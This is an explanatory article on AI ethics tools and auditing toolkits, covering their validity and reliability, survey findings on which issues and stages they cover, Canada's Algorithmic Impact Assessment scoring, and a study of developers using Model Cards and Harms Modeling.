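# The validity and limits of AI ethics tools and auditing toolkits

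## What AI ethics tools are and what it means for one to work

AI ethics tools are questionnaires, templates, processes, software packages and audit procedures that people use to find, measure or reduce ethical problems in AI systems. These problems include discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. Companies apply the tools to their own products, governments publish them for public agencies, and auditors use them to examine clients' systems. Some authors call them "responsible AI tools" or "AI governance tools". An auditing toolkit is an AI ethics tool for examining a system against stated criteria and reporting the result.

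Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its staff complete a self-assessment, an ethics questionnaire whose answers nobody outside the company checks, and find no serious concern. An engineer runs a fairness test and finds that the software recommends men and women at nearly the same rate. Then an outside firm, which neither built the software nor uses it, audits it and reports no problems. What can an applicant, or an employer considering buying the software, conclude from these results?

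Good results from these tools do not yet show much about the software. The staff may have answered honestly about every risk they thought of but overlooked applicants with disabilities. The fairness test would give the same result if the software picked the best-qualified men and chose the women at random. The auditor may have examined last year's version. The software may also be fine. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know what each tool measures, how often it is wrong, and what the company would have done if the result had been bad.

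### From principles to tools

AI ethics tools grew out of statements of principle. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 80 AI ethics frameworks since 2016. Governments, academic groups and companies such as Google and IBM wrote them. The frameworks overlap a good deal, though a review of 84 such documents by Jobin and colleagues found no principle common to all. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half.

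A developer told to "be fair" still doesn't know what to change in the code. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) argued that the field had spent its effort on the "what" of ethical AI and too little on the "how", and they cited a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. They responded with an early typology of existing tools, laid out as a grid. The rows are five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (making a system understandable and someone accountable for it). The columns are seven stages of development, from the first business case to monitoring after launch. They reviewed 425 sources and placed the tools they found in the cells.

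To fill the grid, Morley and colleagues first had to turn each principle into requirements that a tool could address. Justice became, among other things, avoiding unfair bias, making a system accessible, allowing audits and providing redress. Every AI ethics tool involves some such translation, which can lose part of the principle's meaning. Morley and colleagues also found that most of the tools offered little help with using them, and judged their real-world impact unclear until someone tested them in practice. Even so, the number of tools has kept growing, and the catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed 938 in July 2025.

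Definitions of an AI ethics tool vary somewhat. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) places tools between abstract principles and bare mathematical formulas, and excludes both. *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models* (Silva, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) includes SHAP and LIME, two methods that divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. The difference matters little for judging whether tools work, since a software package inherits any faults in its formulas.

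### The main kinds

The OECD catalogue sorts tools into technical, procedural and educational ones. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, uses finer categories, which are more useful for working out what can go wrong.

Practical guidance, such as the US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), offers general advice and points to consider. It doesn't evaluate any particular system, so it can't produce an incorrect evaluation.

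People who build or use an AI system answer self-assessment questionnaires about it. A well-known one is the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) by AI HLEG, an expert group that reported to the European Commission. The group had published ethics guidelines in 2019 with seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. It turned these into a checklist, which it revised after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders.

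A process framework describes activities for an organisation to carry out. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, has four: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and the risks), measure, and manage. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and need not be done in a fixed order. It is revising the framework.

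Technical frameworks give more detail on methods and evidence. The *AI Verify Testing Framework*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, has eleven principles. For each principle, it lists desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and the evidence that would show a process is in place. For example, one process under transparency is to write an internal policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The 2025 version also covers generative AI.

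Some AI ethics tools are software packages, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360. An engineer supplies data and a model's outputs, and the code computes measures of bias or applies methods meant to reduce it.

Scoring schemes turn answers into a number or a class. Canadian federal departments, for example, must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for automated decision systems. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and its 41 mitigation questions up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must apply.

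Tools often combine these kinds. Kaye and Dixon class the Canadian tool as guidance, a questionnaire and a scoring scheme, and AI Verify as guidance, a technical framework and software. An outside audit is distinguished by who does the examining, and it can draw on any of these kinds of tool.

### The chain from a tool to less harm

People want these tools because they want fewer people harmed. Between running a tool and that outcome lie several steps, and for a tool that is supposed to find problems they look roughly like this:

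1. The tool asks about the right thing. With the hiring software, that might be whether qualified people lose out because of their sex, age or disability.
2. It gets a true answer. The data describe the people who really apply, the engineer runs the test correctly, and the staff know the facts and report them.
3. Someone acts. A person with authority over the product reads the result and orders a change.
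4. The system changes. The engineers make a repair that really alters the rankings.
5. People are better off. Qualified applicants who would have lost out now get interviews, which won't happen if recruiters ignore the new rankings.

The whole process can fail more often than not even when each step usually succeeds. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, a real problem would end in relief for the people affected about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

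The right fix depends on which step failed. A tool that measures the wrong thing needs a new measure, and more training for its users won't help. If a sound tool is used carelessly or on data it doesn't suit, its users need to apply it better. If nobody reads a correct finding, the problem is in the organisation, and improving the tool would be wasted effort.

Some tools, such as design workshops, may change what developers build without producing a finding. To work, they still have to direct developers' attention to the right thing and change the resulting system.

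### Validity and reliability

Fairness, like intelligence or social status, is a construct, which is researchers' term for something they can't observe directly and instead infer from things they can. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. It belongs to the first step of the chain, asking about the right thing.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea from the social sciences into the study of AI. One of its examples is US software that selects patients for extra medical support. The support was meant for patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predicted costs of care instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. A model could therefore predict costs very accurately and still select the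 wrong patients. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and list several ways to probe it. These include checking whether a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else, whether it predicts other things that should be related to the construct, and whether it agrees with established measures. Agreement can mislead, because two measures may share the same error. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending will probably agree if both count arrests as crimes. Two ethics tools built on the same proxy would agree for the same reason.

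Fairness poses a further difficulty because people disagree about what it is. One person may want all groups to be selected at equal rates, while another may want equally qualified people to be treated equally. Nobody can determine whether a test measures fairness until someone states which idea of fairness it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness formulas are often disputes about values.

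Reliability is the degree to which a tool gives the same result when different people use it, or when the same people use it again. It matters for accuracy because if two runs on an unchanged system give different results, at least one of them is wrong. In one of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, a New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change that probably had more to do with the measure than with the teacher.

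Scoring rules can magnify small disagreements. Suppose two teams assess the same project with the Canadian tool. Both give it 90 of the 169 risk points, but one team awards 62 mitigation points and the other 61. The 80% threshold falls at 61.6. The first team's project gets the discount and ends at 45%, Level II; the second team's stays at 53%, Level III, with different obligations. (This is arithmetic on the published rules, not an observed case.)

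A measure can be reliable without being valid. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low will show 36.5°C every time for a patient with a fever of 38.5°C. Its readings are consistent but wrong. Random errors that centre on zero cancel out over many readings, so the average approaches the true value, but a constant error remains however many readings are averaged. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating systematic errors as a problem of validity and random errors as one of reliability.

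Errors can also differ between groups, which is worse for a fairness measure. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who used those profiles to compare men's and women's heights would overestimate the gap, however many profiles they collected.

### How often a tool is wrong

Many AI ethics tools give a verdict of pass or flag. Two rates measure how accurate these verdicts are: sensitivity, the share of real problems that a tool flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of problem-free cases that it flags. A high false alarm rate can also make a tool less effective because people who have investigated many false alarms may stop acting on its warnings.

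These two numbers determine how much a buyer can learn from a pass. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring systems are unfair in the relevant sense. A tool flags 15 of the 20, for a sensitivity of 75%, and 8 of the 80 sound ones, for a false alarm rate of 10%. The other 77 systems pass, 5 of them unfair, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is unfair from 20% to about 6.5%. If the tool caught only 5 of the 20, with the same false alarms, 87 systems would pass, 15 of them unfair. The chance would then be about 17%, and a buyer would learn almost nothing from a pass.

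The hiring software described at the start passed three examinations. If each examination had the better of these two error profiles and their errors were independent, three passes would reduce the chance of a problem to about half a per cent. But if all three relied on the same applicant records from the vendor and therefore missed the same problems, three passes would provide little more evidence than one.

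All of these figures are invented. Finding the real ones requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a problem exists, to compare with the tool's results. A doctor who wants to know how often a scan misses tumours can compare scans with biopsies. There may be no equivalent of a biopsy for unfairness or opacity, and people have to agree on what would count as a problem before anyone can count the misses.

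### Whether using a tool changes anything

Usability is how easily the intended users can work with a tool. Even a tool that addresses the right question and can answer it correctly may be hard to use. People may then avoid it, or give hasty or confused answers that make its results wrong. Berman and colleagues found that most published evaluations of AI ethics tools test usability, but being easy to use doesn't make a tool useful.

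Efficacy is whether a tool can produce the desired result under favourable test conditions. Effectiveness is whether using it in real work causes the desired change, so it covers the later steps of the chain, from someone acting to people being better off. Fewer complaints after a firm adopts a tool would not be enough to show this, because the firm may have been careful all along. Berman and colleagues suggest that one sign of an effective template for documenting datasets would be less misuse of data in a company as a result of adopting it, but they add that such measures may not exist yet for many of these tools' goals.

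External validity is the extent to which a finding carries over to people and places outside the study. The next user can rely on a good result at any step of the chain only as far as it carries over to their own setting. Berman and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with a software toolkit. If the computer and the data resemble those at work, the study is decent evidence that people can use the toolkit in their jobs. It's much weaker evidence that the toolkit will change what their company builds, because the laboratory has no colleagues, deadlines or managers. Even a successful trial in a real workplace may not carry over to another one. A toolkit that helped a large bank with its own fairness specialists may do nothing for a ten-person recruitment firm where nobody is free to delay a release.

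## Which ethical issues, people and stages the tools cover

AI ethics tools cover some problems much better than others. An employer can easily find a package that compares how often hiring software recommends men and women, but will find much less help in deciding whether software should rank applicants at all. Five groups of researchers have surveyed which issues, people and stages of development the tools address. Their findings broadly agree, though their numbers are hard to compare.

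### What the surveys counted

In the largest survey, Papademas and colleagues counted how many of the 938 entries in the OECD catalogue as of 17 July 2025 carried each of the OECD's labels, such as fairness or privacy. Transparency was the most common label, followed by fairness and robustness (whether a system stays stable and safe). Few tools addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Checklists and other procedural tools most often covered transparency, fairness and privacy. Educational tools were the rarest type.

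Twenty-four of the entries are trust marks, certification schemes that label an AI system or its maker as trustworthy if it meets set criteria. Papademas and colleagues found that most of these marks concern testing or monitoring, and fewer concern planning, design or data collection. The marks' main audiences are data scientists, developers and business leaders. In their abstract, Papademas and colleagues extend the finding about stages to "most tools and certifications", but they base this on the marks alone, which make up under 3% of the catalogue. The emphasis on late stages isn't very surprising, since a mark certifies something that already exists.

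These counts also depend on how the OECD fills its catalogue. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, anyone can submit a tool, and an automated process adds popular AI projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ChatGPT then labels those projects by principle, stage and intended user, and a review follows. Adding projects that are popular with programmers increases the number of technical tools. Papademas and colleagues used the labels without rechecking them, so the broad ranking is more reliable than small differences within it.

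In *Decoding AI ethics*, Portegies, Hajri and colleagues (2025) coded 87 tools by ethical principle, by approach (technological, societal or a mixture) and by who carries out the assessment. They found that the tools emphasised some principles more than others and that only a few stressed a societal approach. The tools also relied heavily on self-assessment, which leaves the judgement to people with a stake in the result.

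The most detailed figures on stages and people come from *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 1,313 papers, identified 226 tools that gave concrete guidance, and sorted them by nine stages and six roles. Two team members labelled a subset separately and mostly agreed. The published percentages cover only the 82 tools whose makers reported some kind of validation, and a tool can count under several stages.

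| Stage the tool addresses | Share of the 82 tools |
|---|---|
| Value proposition (is AI worth using here?) | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing | 47.6% |
| Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

The 82 tools most often address developers (78.0%), followed by designers (53.7%). Only 18.3% address an organisation's leaders. Even fewer address end-users, such as a recruiter working with the software's rankings (11.0%), or affected communities, such as the applicants (9.8%, or eight tools).

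Two earlier surveys are smaller. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, found 57 candidate toolkits in mid-2021 and picked 27 for variety, so the proportions in their sample don't describe toolkits in general. Their study is valuable mainly for its close reading. Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, narrowed 169 documents from 2016 to 2020 down to 39 practical tools. They compared these with older practices such as environmental impact assessment, in which public participation is mandatory. In its summary of the study, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute highlights two gaps they found, in participation and in auditing.

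### Where the surveys agree

The tools cover affected people poorly, according to almost every survey that checked. Many of the toolkits that Wong and colleagues read urge developers to consult outsiders but don't explain how. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit, for example, lists "marginalized populations" among the people to consider but gives no guidance on how to find or work with them. One exception is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors.

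The few tools for affected people are often used after a system has launched. Kuehnert and colleagues mention a method for detecting whether someone's writing was used to train a model and a browser extension that shows who may be targeting a person with political advertisements. By the time either tool detects something, the harm may already have happened.

Even the count of eight tools may be too high. It includes Model Cards, a template for summarising a model's intended use, performance and risks, because its makers meant it partly for the public. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research in which the template's emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms, which may matter more to affected communities. Surveys that sort tools by intended audience can't show whether that audience benefits from them.

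The findings on early design also agree. Only 14 of the 82 tools address whether AI is worth using, and the trust marks also cover little of the planning stage.

There is less evidence that the tools neglect sustainability. It comes mainly from the OECD catalogue, although Papademas and colleagues cite a review of 200 ethics guidelines that found the same neglect. The gap doesn't seem to be closing. In mid-November 2026, the catalogue's front page showed 20 entries from the previous five weeks, 13 of them technical, and none of their descriptions mentioned environmental impact. At least eight concerned security, including tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. Security may therefore no longer be the gap it was in July 2025, though 20 entries are a small sample.

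### Where the numbers can't be compared

The surveys seem to contradict each other on some stages. Papademas and colleagues found that trust marks neglect data collection and concentrate on monitoring. Kuehnert and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with half of the tools they surveyed addressing data collection and about a quarter addressing monitoring. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a review of governance frameworks, is closer to Papademas and colleagues because it found more specific guidance for deployment than for handling data and training models.

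All three are probably right, but about different tools. Certifiers and regulators deal with products, while researchers publish methods for working on datasets and models, and Kuehnert and colleagues searched researchers' papers. The claim that "the tools neglect deployment" is therefore unreliable unless it specifies which tools.

The categories also differ. Kuehnert and colleagues classify a tool by the stage it addresses, so a model card counts under statistical modelling even if people read it only after launch. Ayling and Chapman record the stage at which people use a tool, which could put the same card under deployment.

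Labels for ethical issues cause similar problems. The OECD separates transparency from explainability, whereas the grid of Morley and colleagues uses one broader principle, explicability. Few tools in the OECD catalogue appear to address explainability, but Kuehnert and colleagues list it as a common purpose of the tools they reviewed. Some of the apparent shortage may be due to labelling.

The gaps a survey finds also depend on which tools it excludes. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools for governments and policymakers, and very narrow tools, such as those for a single explanation method. Some of the excluded government tools may address the early decision about whether to use AI, in which case the 17.1% figure understates coverage of that stage.

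The number of tools is a poor measure of coverage. Fifty packages that compute the same fairness measures add little to the first one, while a single good procedure for consulting applicants might be enough for many employers. None of the surveys measures how often people use each tool. The counts are good evidence of where toolmakers have put their effort, but weaker evidence of which problems organisations leave unexamined.

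### Why coverage drifts towards what developers can count and control

Papademas and colleagues argue that people build tools for the values that are easiest to formalise, measure and govern. This is plausible, because a tool is more worth building if many people can reuse it. A program that compares selection rates needs only a table with one column for sex and another for the outcome, so the same code can serve thousands of people dealing with jobs, loans or university places. One of the November 2026 entries in the OECD catalogue lets a beginner upload a spreadsheet, pick two columns and get a short report on bias. Finding out whether applicants object to being ranked by software takes interviews, and the answers may not apply to the next employer, so there is much less to turn into a reusable tool.

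Ease of measurement can't be the whole explanation, though, because electricity use is much easier to measure than fairness, and sustainability still has few tools. Demand also matters. Papademas and colleagues suggest that public and regulatory pressure over biased algorithms drove the growth in fairness tools, while rules on environmental impact are rarer. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found a related skew in federal documents, which address security, robustness and governance risks more often than most socioeconomic and environmental ones.

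Another part of the explanation is that developers can change the training data, the model and the cut-off score, but usually can't change the company's business model or make recruiters follow the rankings. Technology companies produced 16 of the 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied. Most of the 27 offered technical tasks that developers and data scientists could fit into their existing routines. Some proposed team discussions but gave little guidance on what a worker should do if the rest of the team disagrees. Only one, Design Ethically, included resources for workplace organising.

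*The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits* (Hollanek, 2024) reviews earlier surveys and is more critical, concluding that most toolkits treat ethics too narrowly to challenge how companies already work. Hollanek also describes alternatives, some of which draw on feminist theory and critical design, so the narrowness doesn't come from the toolkit format alone.

Wong and colleagues also worry that practitioners may stop regarding problems outside a toolkit as ethical issues at all. This is plausible, since a developer who has completed every item has some reason to feel finished. But Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' contents and didn't observe people using them, so this remains a hypothesis.

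### Whether to build the system at all

A fairness test doesn't assess whether a system should exist. Suppose hiring software scores applicants on their facial expressions in a video, and the scores predict job performance no better than chance. The software could still recommend men and women at equal rates. If the rates differed, an engineer could equalize them, but the employer would still be rejecting applicants at random.

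*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, relates this to what Raji and colleagues call the fallacy of AI functionality, the assumption that a system basically works and needs only some repair to be fair or safe. The paper also cites a stronger argument, that systems which predict individuals' futures to make decisions about them are so flawed in current use that people should presume them illegitimate. Even if that argument is wrong, a tool that can only recommend repairs will give the wrong answer whenever a system should not be built, however accurate its measurements.

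None of the 82 tools in Kuehnert and colleagues' tables addresses both end-users and the question of whether AI is worth using. Only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, involves affected communities in that question.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 academic and other sources and sorted the reasons organisations abandon AI projects into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. They then examined real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners, and found that reasons unrelated to ethics often drove the decision.

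This suggests that questions that don't look ethical can be useful. One development problem Chappidi and Singh list is that a team couldn't measure what it wanted to predict. A manager who would dismiss a concern about dignity might cancel the facial-expression software if told that nobody can show it works. Chappidi and Singh also point out that abandoning a project can be a loss if the system would have helped people, so a tool for this stage has to allow for either continuing or abandoning the project.

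Some newer tools support early design, which weakens the claim that this stage has no support. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, describes Farsight and ExploreGen, which use language models to suggest likely uses and harms while developers are still building a prototype. The suggestions may well include harms that a team had overlooked, but they are a language model's guesses, and the people who might be harmed have no say in them. *PASTA* adds that such tools focus narrowly on harms from particular uses and typically leave out matters such as data governance and legal compliance.

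### Whether a set of tools can fill the gaps

Defenders of the tools can reply that no single tool has to cover everything, just as a hospital doesn't need its thermometers to detect broken bones because it also has an X-ray machine. This is a good reply if other tools cover what the first one misses and somebody is responsible for choosing which tools to use together.

The coverage data only partly support the first point. An organisation can assemble a respectable set of tools for data, modelling and testing, but it will find few for consulting affected people early on. Only two of the 82 tools cover all nine stages: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which is written for auditors, and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. The checklist is about fairness, so an organisation using it would still need another tool for issues such as energy use.

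Problems can also arise between the areas that separate tools cover. AI Fairness 360 addresses data processing, modelling and testing. Kuehnert and colleagues contrast this with a study by Cheng and Chouldechova of child abuse hotlines, in which different workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. Similarly, the hiring software might rank men and women fairly while recruiters override it more often when a woman comes first. Someone would have to compare the rankings with the final decisions to find this, because tests of the software and its data would not detect it.

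By default, no one is responsible for choosing the set of tools. Kuehnert and colleagues found that it's often unclear who in an organisation should use a given tool, and when. Leaders have the authority to settle this, but only 15 of the 82 tools are aimed at them. The OECD catalogue helps people find tools, but the OECD doesn't endorse them and acknowledges that it's harder to know which are most effective than to find them. With the hiring software, the vendor might test for bias and the employer's lawyers might check privacy, each assuming the other had spoken to disabled applicants.

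Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using their grid of roles and stages to assign responsibilities, as project managers do with a responsibility chart. This would at least show which cells are empty. An employer could first list the ways this software might hurt people, then look for a tool for each, and assign a named person to investigate any harms that have no tool.

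## Questionnaires and documents that developers fill in themselves

People who assess a system against a list of possible harms usually do so by filling in a form. Many AI ethics tools rely on self-assessment, which may be partly because forms are cheap and don't require giving outsiders access. The people who answer often know the system better than anyone else, but they also tend to want it to go ahead, and they may have no way of knowing some of its effects.

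Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a good case to study, because federal departments have to publish their completed questionnaires.

### How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a level

The Government of Canada divides the questions into eight areas, each with its own maximum:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
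| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

A final score of up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Level IV brings the heaviest set of obligations, but no score disqualifies a project.

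The 15% discount for a mitigation score of 80% or more can move a project from Level III to Level II, as in the earlier example of two teams. Under the directive behind the tool, a Level II system may make decisions without any person directly involved, but higher levels require more human involvement.

Adding up points this way creates faults in the measure that more careful answers wouldn't fix. Suppose a department gave the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions, which cover rights, health, income and whether the effects can be reversed, and scored nothing elsewhere. Its 52 points would be 31% of the maximum, or Level II, "moderate impact". Real projects will pick up points in other areas, but this one would need about 34 more to reach Level III. The 67 mitigation points outside consultation are 87% of the mitigation total, so a department can earn the discount without any points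 for consulting anyone.

One example is the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* that Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) completed for a prototype assistant. The assistant is meant to look up information and recommend steps to the staff who close public servants' unresolved pay cases, which are backlogged. PSPC filled in the form at the design stage, when the prototype ran on synthetic data (artificial records that resemble the real ones).

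PSPC used an older version of the tool, for which the Government of Canada set maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The project scored 54 risk points, 31 of them from questions about data. It earned 37 mitigation points, just enough to pass 80% of the maximum, so its risk score fell from 54 (43% of the maximum) to 46 (37%). Both scores put the project at Level II.

At least 30 of the 37 mitigation points came from questions about the future, such as whether the department will keep a log of changes to the model. PSPC also answered that clients would have no recourse process for challenging a decision. It still received the deduction, because points for audit trails and access controls can make up for the lack of one.

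### Why the answers can be wrong

The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points. For risk questions it has the opposite effect, because a risk that nobody has looked into scores the same as no risk. A project that would score 88 of the 169 points (52%) drops to 49.7%, which puts it in Level II, if the team doesn't know the answer to one question worth 4 points.

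The people most likely to fill in the form may also lack the knowledge to do it well. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports a Treasury Board official's concern that technical staff without legal or social expertise may be ill-equipped to complete the assessment. The official instructions recommend a team from several disciplines, which should help if departments can assemble one.

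Errors also arise because people read questions differently. PSPC scored a benefit as a risk when it answered a question about how a decision would affect people's health and well-being. It chose "moderate impact", which added 2 points, and explained that automating repetitive work would bring its staff "improved job satisfaction and reduced stress levels". For effects on economic interests it chose "little to no impact" and wrote mainly about operational savings, although the system is supposed to help sort out people's pay. Elsewhere it rated the effects as small because the prototype used synthetic data, but a working system would use real data.

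Misreadings like these can raise or lower the score, and better guidance might prevent many of them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists a guide written partly to make answers more consistent, so officials evidently thought consistency could improve.

Departments also have a reason to answer favourably, since a lower level means fewer obligations. PSPC's mitigation score is exactly at the threshold, which looks a little suspicious. But the discount didn't change the project's level, and PSPC gave several unflattering answers, including that its clients were vulnerable and that the project was under intense public scrutiny or prone to litigation. A better test would be to collect many completed assessments and see whether mitigation scores cluster just above 80%. There may not be enough assessments yet, as World Privacy Forum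 (2024) counted 22 published by August of that year.

Finally, a form can miss a problem because nobody asks the people who would raise it. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications into tiers by complexity. The system automatically approves eligibility in some cases, while officers make all refusals. The immigration department placed it at Level II and rated its effects on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can't refuse anyone.

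Das and colleagues compared this with discussions among applicants in five Reddit forums. About 5% of the 3,227 posts they collected fell into groups specific to these visas. Applicants wrote a lot about waiting. In one thread, the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. In another, a pregnant woman was trying to work out whether her parents, who had already been refused once, could come in time for the birth.

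These posts don't show that the department's rating was wrong. Applicants couldn't see what the sorting system had done with their files, the delays may have had other causes, and the system may have shortened the average wait. But a system that never refuses anyone can still affect who waits longest. Das and colleagues found little in the assessment about how the sorting affected processing. Only nine of the 65 risk questions have room for a long answer, which leaves few places to record a concern that the question-writers didn't anticipate.

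### Who checks the answers

Some of these answers are checked. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Levels II to IV need a review by at least one expert, or two at Level IV, before the system goes into use. The reviewer starts by comparing the answers with the available evidence. If they don't match, the review is supposed to stop until the department has resolved the differences. The department must then publish the review or a plain-language summary.

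This makes the Canadian tool more than a self-assessment, though the check has limits. The department chooses the reviewer and supplies most of the documents. The guide warns about conflicts of interest and advises choosing someone from outside the department, but the reviewer doesn't have to reproduce the system's results. In the visa case, Das and colleagues found that the National Research Council mostly evaluated the modelling. The Council praised the approach as simple and clear and suggested trying more complex models, which the immigration department declined because they are harder to explain. Such advice is useful, but a reviewer who concentrates on modelling is unlikely to notice that the assessment contains little about waiting.

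Level I projects need no peer review. One example in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a system for managing a claims workload, which had a risk score of 30. It also required no analysis of effects by gender and no public notice.

The discount can therefore exempt a project from the review that would have checked its mitigation answers. A project with 49 risk points, or 29% of the current maximum, belongs in Level II and needs a reviewer. If the department claims enough mitigation measures, the score falls to 24.6% and the project moves to Level I, where no expert has to verify that the measures exist. The Treasury Board Secretariat still oversees compliance and departments should have evidence ready on request, but that is weaker than a compulsory review. Applying the discount only after a reviewer had confirmed the mitigation answers would close this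 gap.

### What developers noticed when they used four tools

The Canadian example shows how answers can go wrong. Silva and colleagues instead studied how much questionnaires help the people who fill them in, working with developers of Portuguese language models. They surveyed 213 AI ethics tools available by July 2023 and looked for ones that developers could apply by themselves to a finished model. They excluded tools that were purely technical, didn't suit language models, or covered fewer than three ethical principles. Eight remained, and they picked four with different formats.

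The Model Cards template has nine sections, covering the model's details, intended use, relevant factors (such as groups of people), performance measures, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. FactSheets is a longer questionnaire in which a supplier describes an AI service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (where it came from). ALTAI, the European expert group's checklist, consists mostly of yes-or-no questions under the group's seven requirements. Microsoft's Harms Modeling lists possible harms, from physical injury to voter manipulation, and developers rate each one's severity, scale, probability and frequency.

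Silva and colleagues first ran a pilot with three developers of CAPIVARA, a model from their own research group. An interviewer read out the questions and the developers answered together.

| Tool | Questions or fields | Interview time | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Cards | 25 | 2 hours | 4.33 |
| FactSheets | 119 | 2 hours | 3.67 |
| ALTAI | 142 | 3 hours | 2.00 |
| Harms Modeling | 94 | 4 hours | 4.67 |

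ALTAI did badly because the developers found its questions hard to understand, even with the glossary. Its yes-or-no answers also produced a poor final document. Yet when Silva and colleagues asked which tool had most helped identify ethical considerations, one of the three developers chose ALTAI, so people can learn something from a tool they dislike using.

The pilot is weak evidence about which tool is best. It had only three participants, all from the researchers' own group, and they used Harms Modeling last, after about seven hours of practice with the other tools.

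For the main study, Silva and colleagues kept the two highest-rated tools, Model Cards and Harms Modeling. They recruited 11 developers from four other Portuguese language models and alternated the order of the tools. The interviews took about 35 hours in total. Ten of the developers then completed a questionnaire on the tools and on 24 possible risks, 21 from an existing list for language models and three concerning Portuguese.

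None of the ten developers had previously carried out an ethical evaluation of their model. All who took a position agreed that Model Cards and Harms Modeling were both useful for identifying risks, although most also said that identifying ethical considerations with them was complicated. Model Cards got the higher average rating (4.1 against 3.6), and eight of the ten would rather use it again than the other. Some developers found Harms Modeling too general and said many of its questions didn't seem to apply to a language model.

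Harms Modeling seems to have brought out more ethical considerations, though. Eight of the ten developers said its final document revealed the most. For 22 of the 24 risks, more developers chose Harms Modeling than Model Cards as the tool that had best addressed the risk. But the developers wanted to share only the Model Cards document publicly, because it was clearer and easier to read, so outsiders would not have seen the more revealing one.

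In their abstract, Silva and colleagues conclude that the tools did not help identify potential negative impacts for Portuguese. This fits the pilot, in which two of the three developers said that no tool had addressed the poor representation of Brazilian or Portuguese-speaking cultures. It fits the main study much less well, since seven of the ten developers there credited one of the two tools with addressing these risks. A narrower criticism holds up better. Neither tool has questions about accents, slang or regional expressions, so a developer could complete every field without considering whether the model works for someone from rural Bahia.

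### Developers of the same model disagreed

The most striking result is how unreliable the answers were, since developers of the same model often disagreed about its risks. Silva and colleagues asked the developers of four models individually whether their own model had each of the 24 risks. Developers of the same model gave different answers for 38 of the 96 combinations of model and risk, a count that comes from adding up the published results by group. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, there would have been about 60 such disagreements, so the developers agreed more often than chance. But they still disagreed on these 38 after spending two to three months discussing their model together in interviews meant to produce a joint answer.

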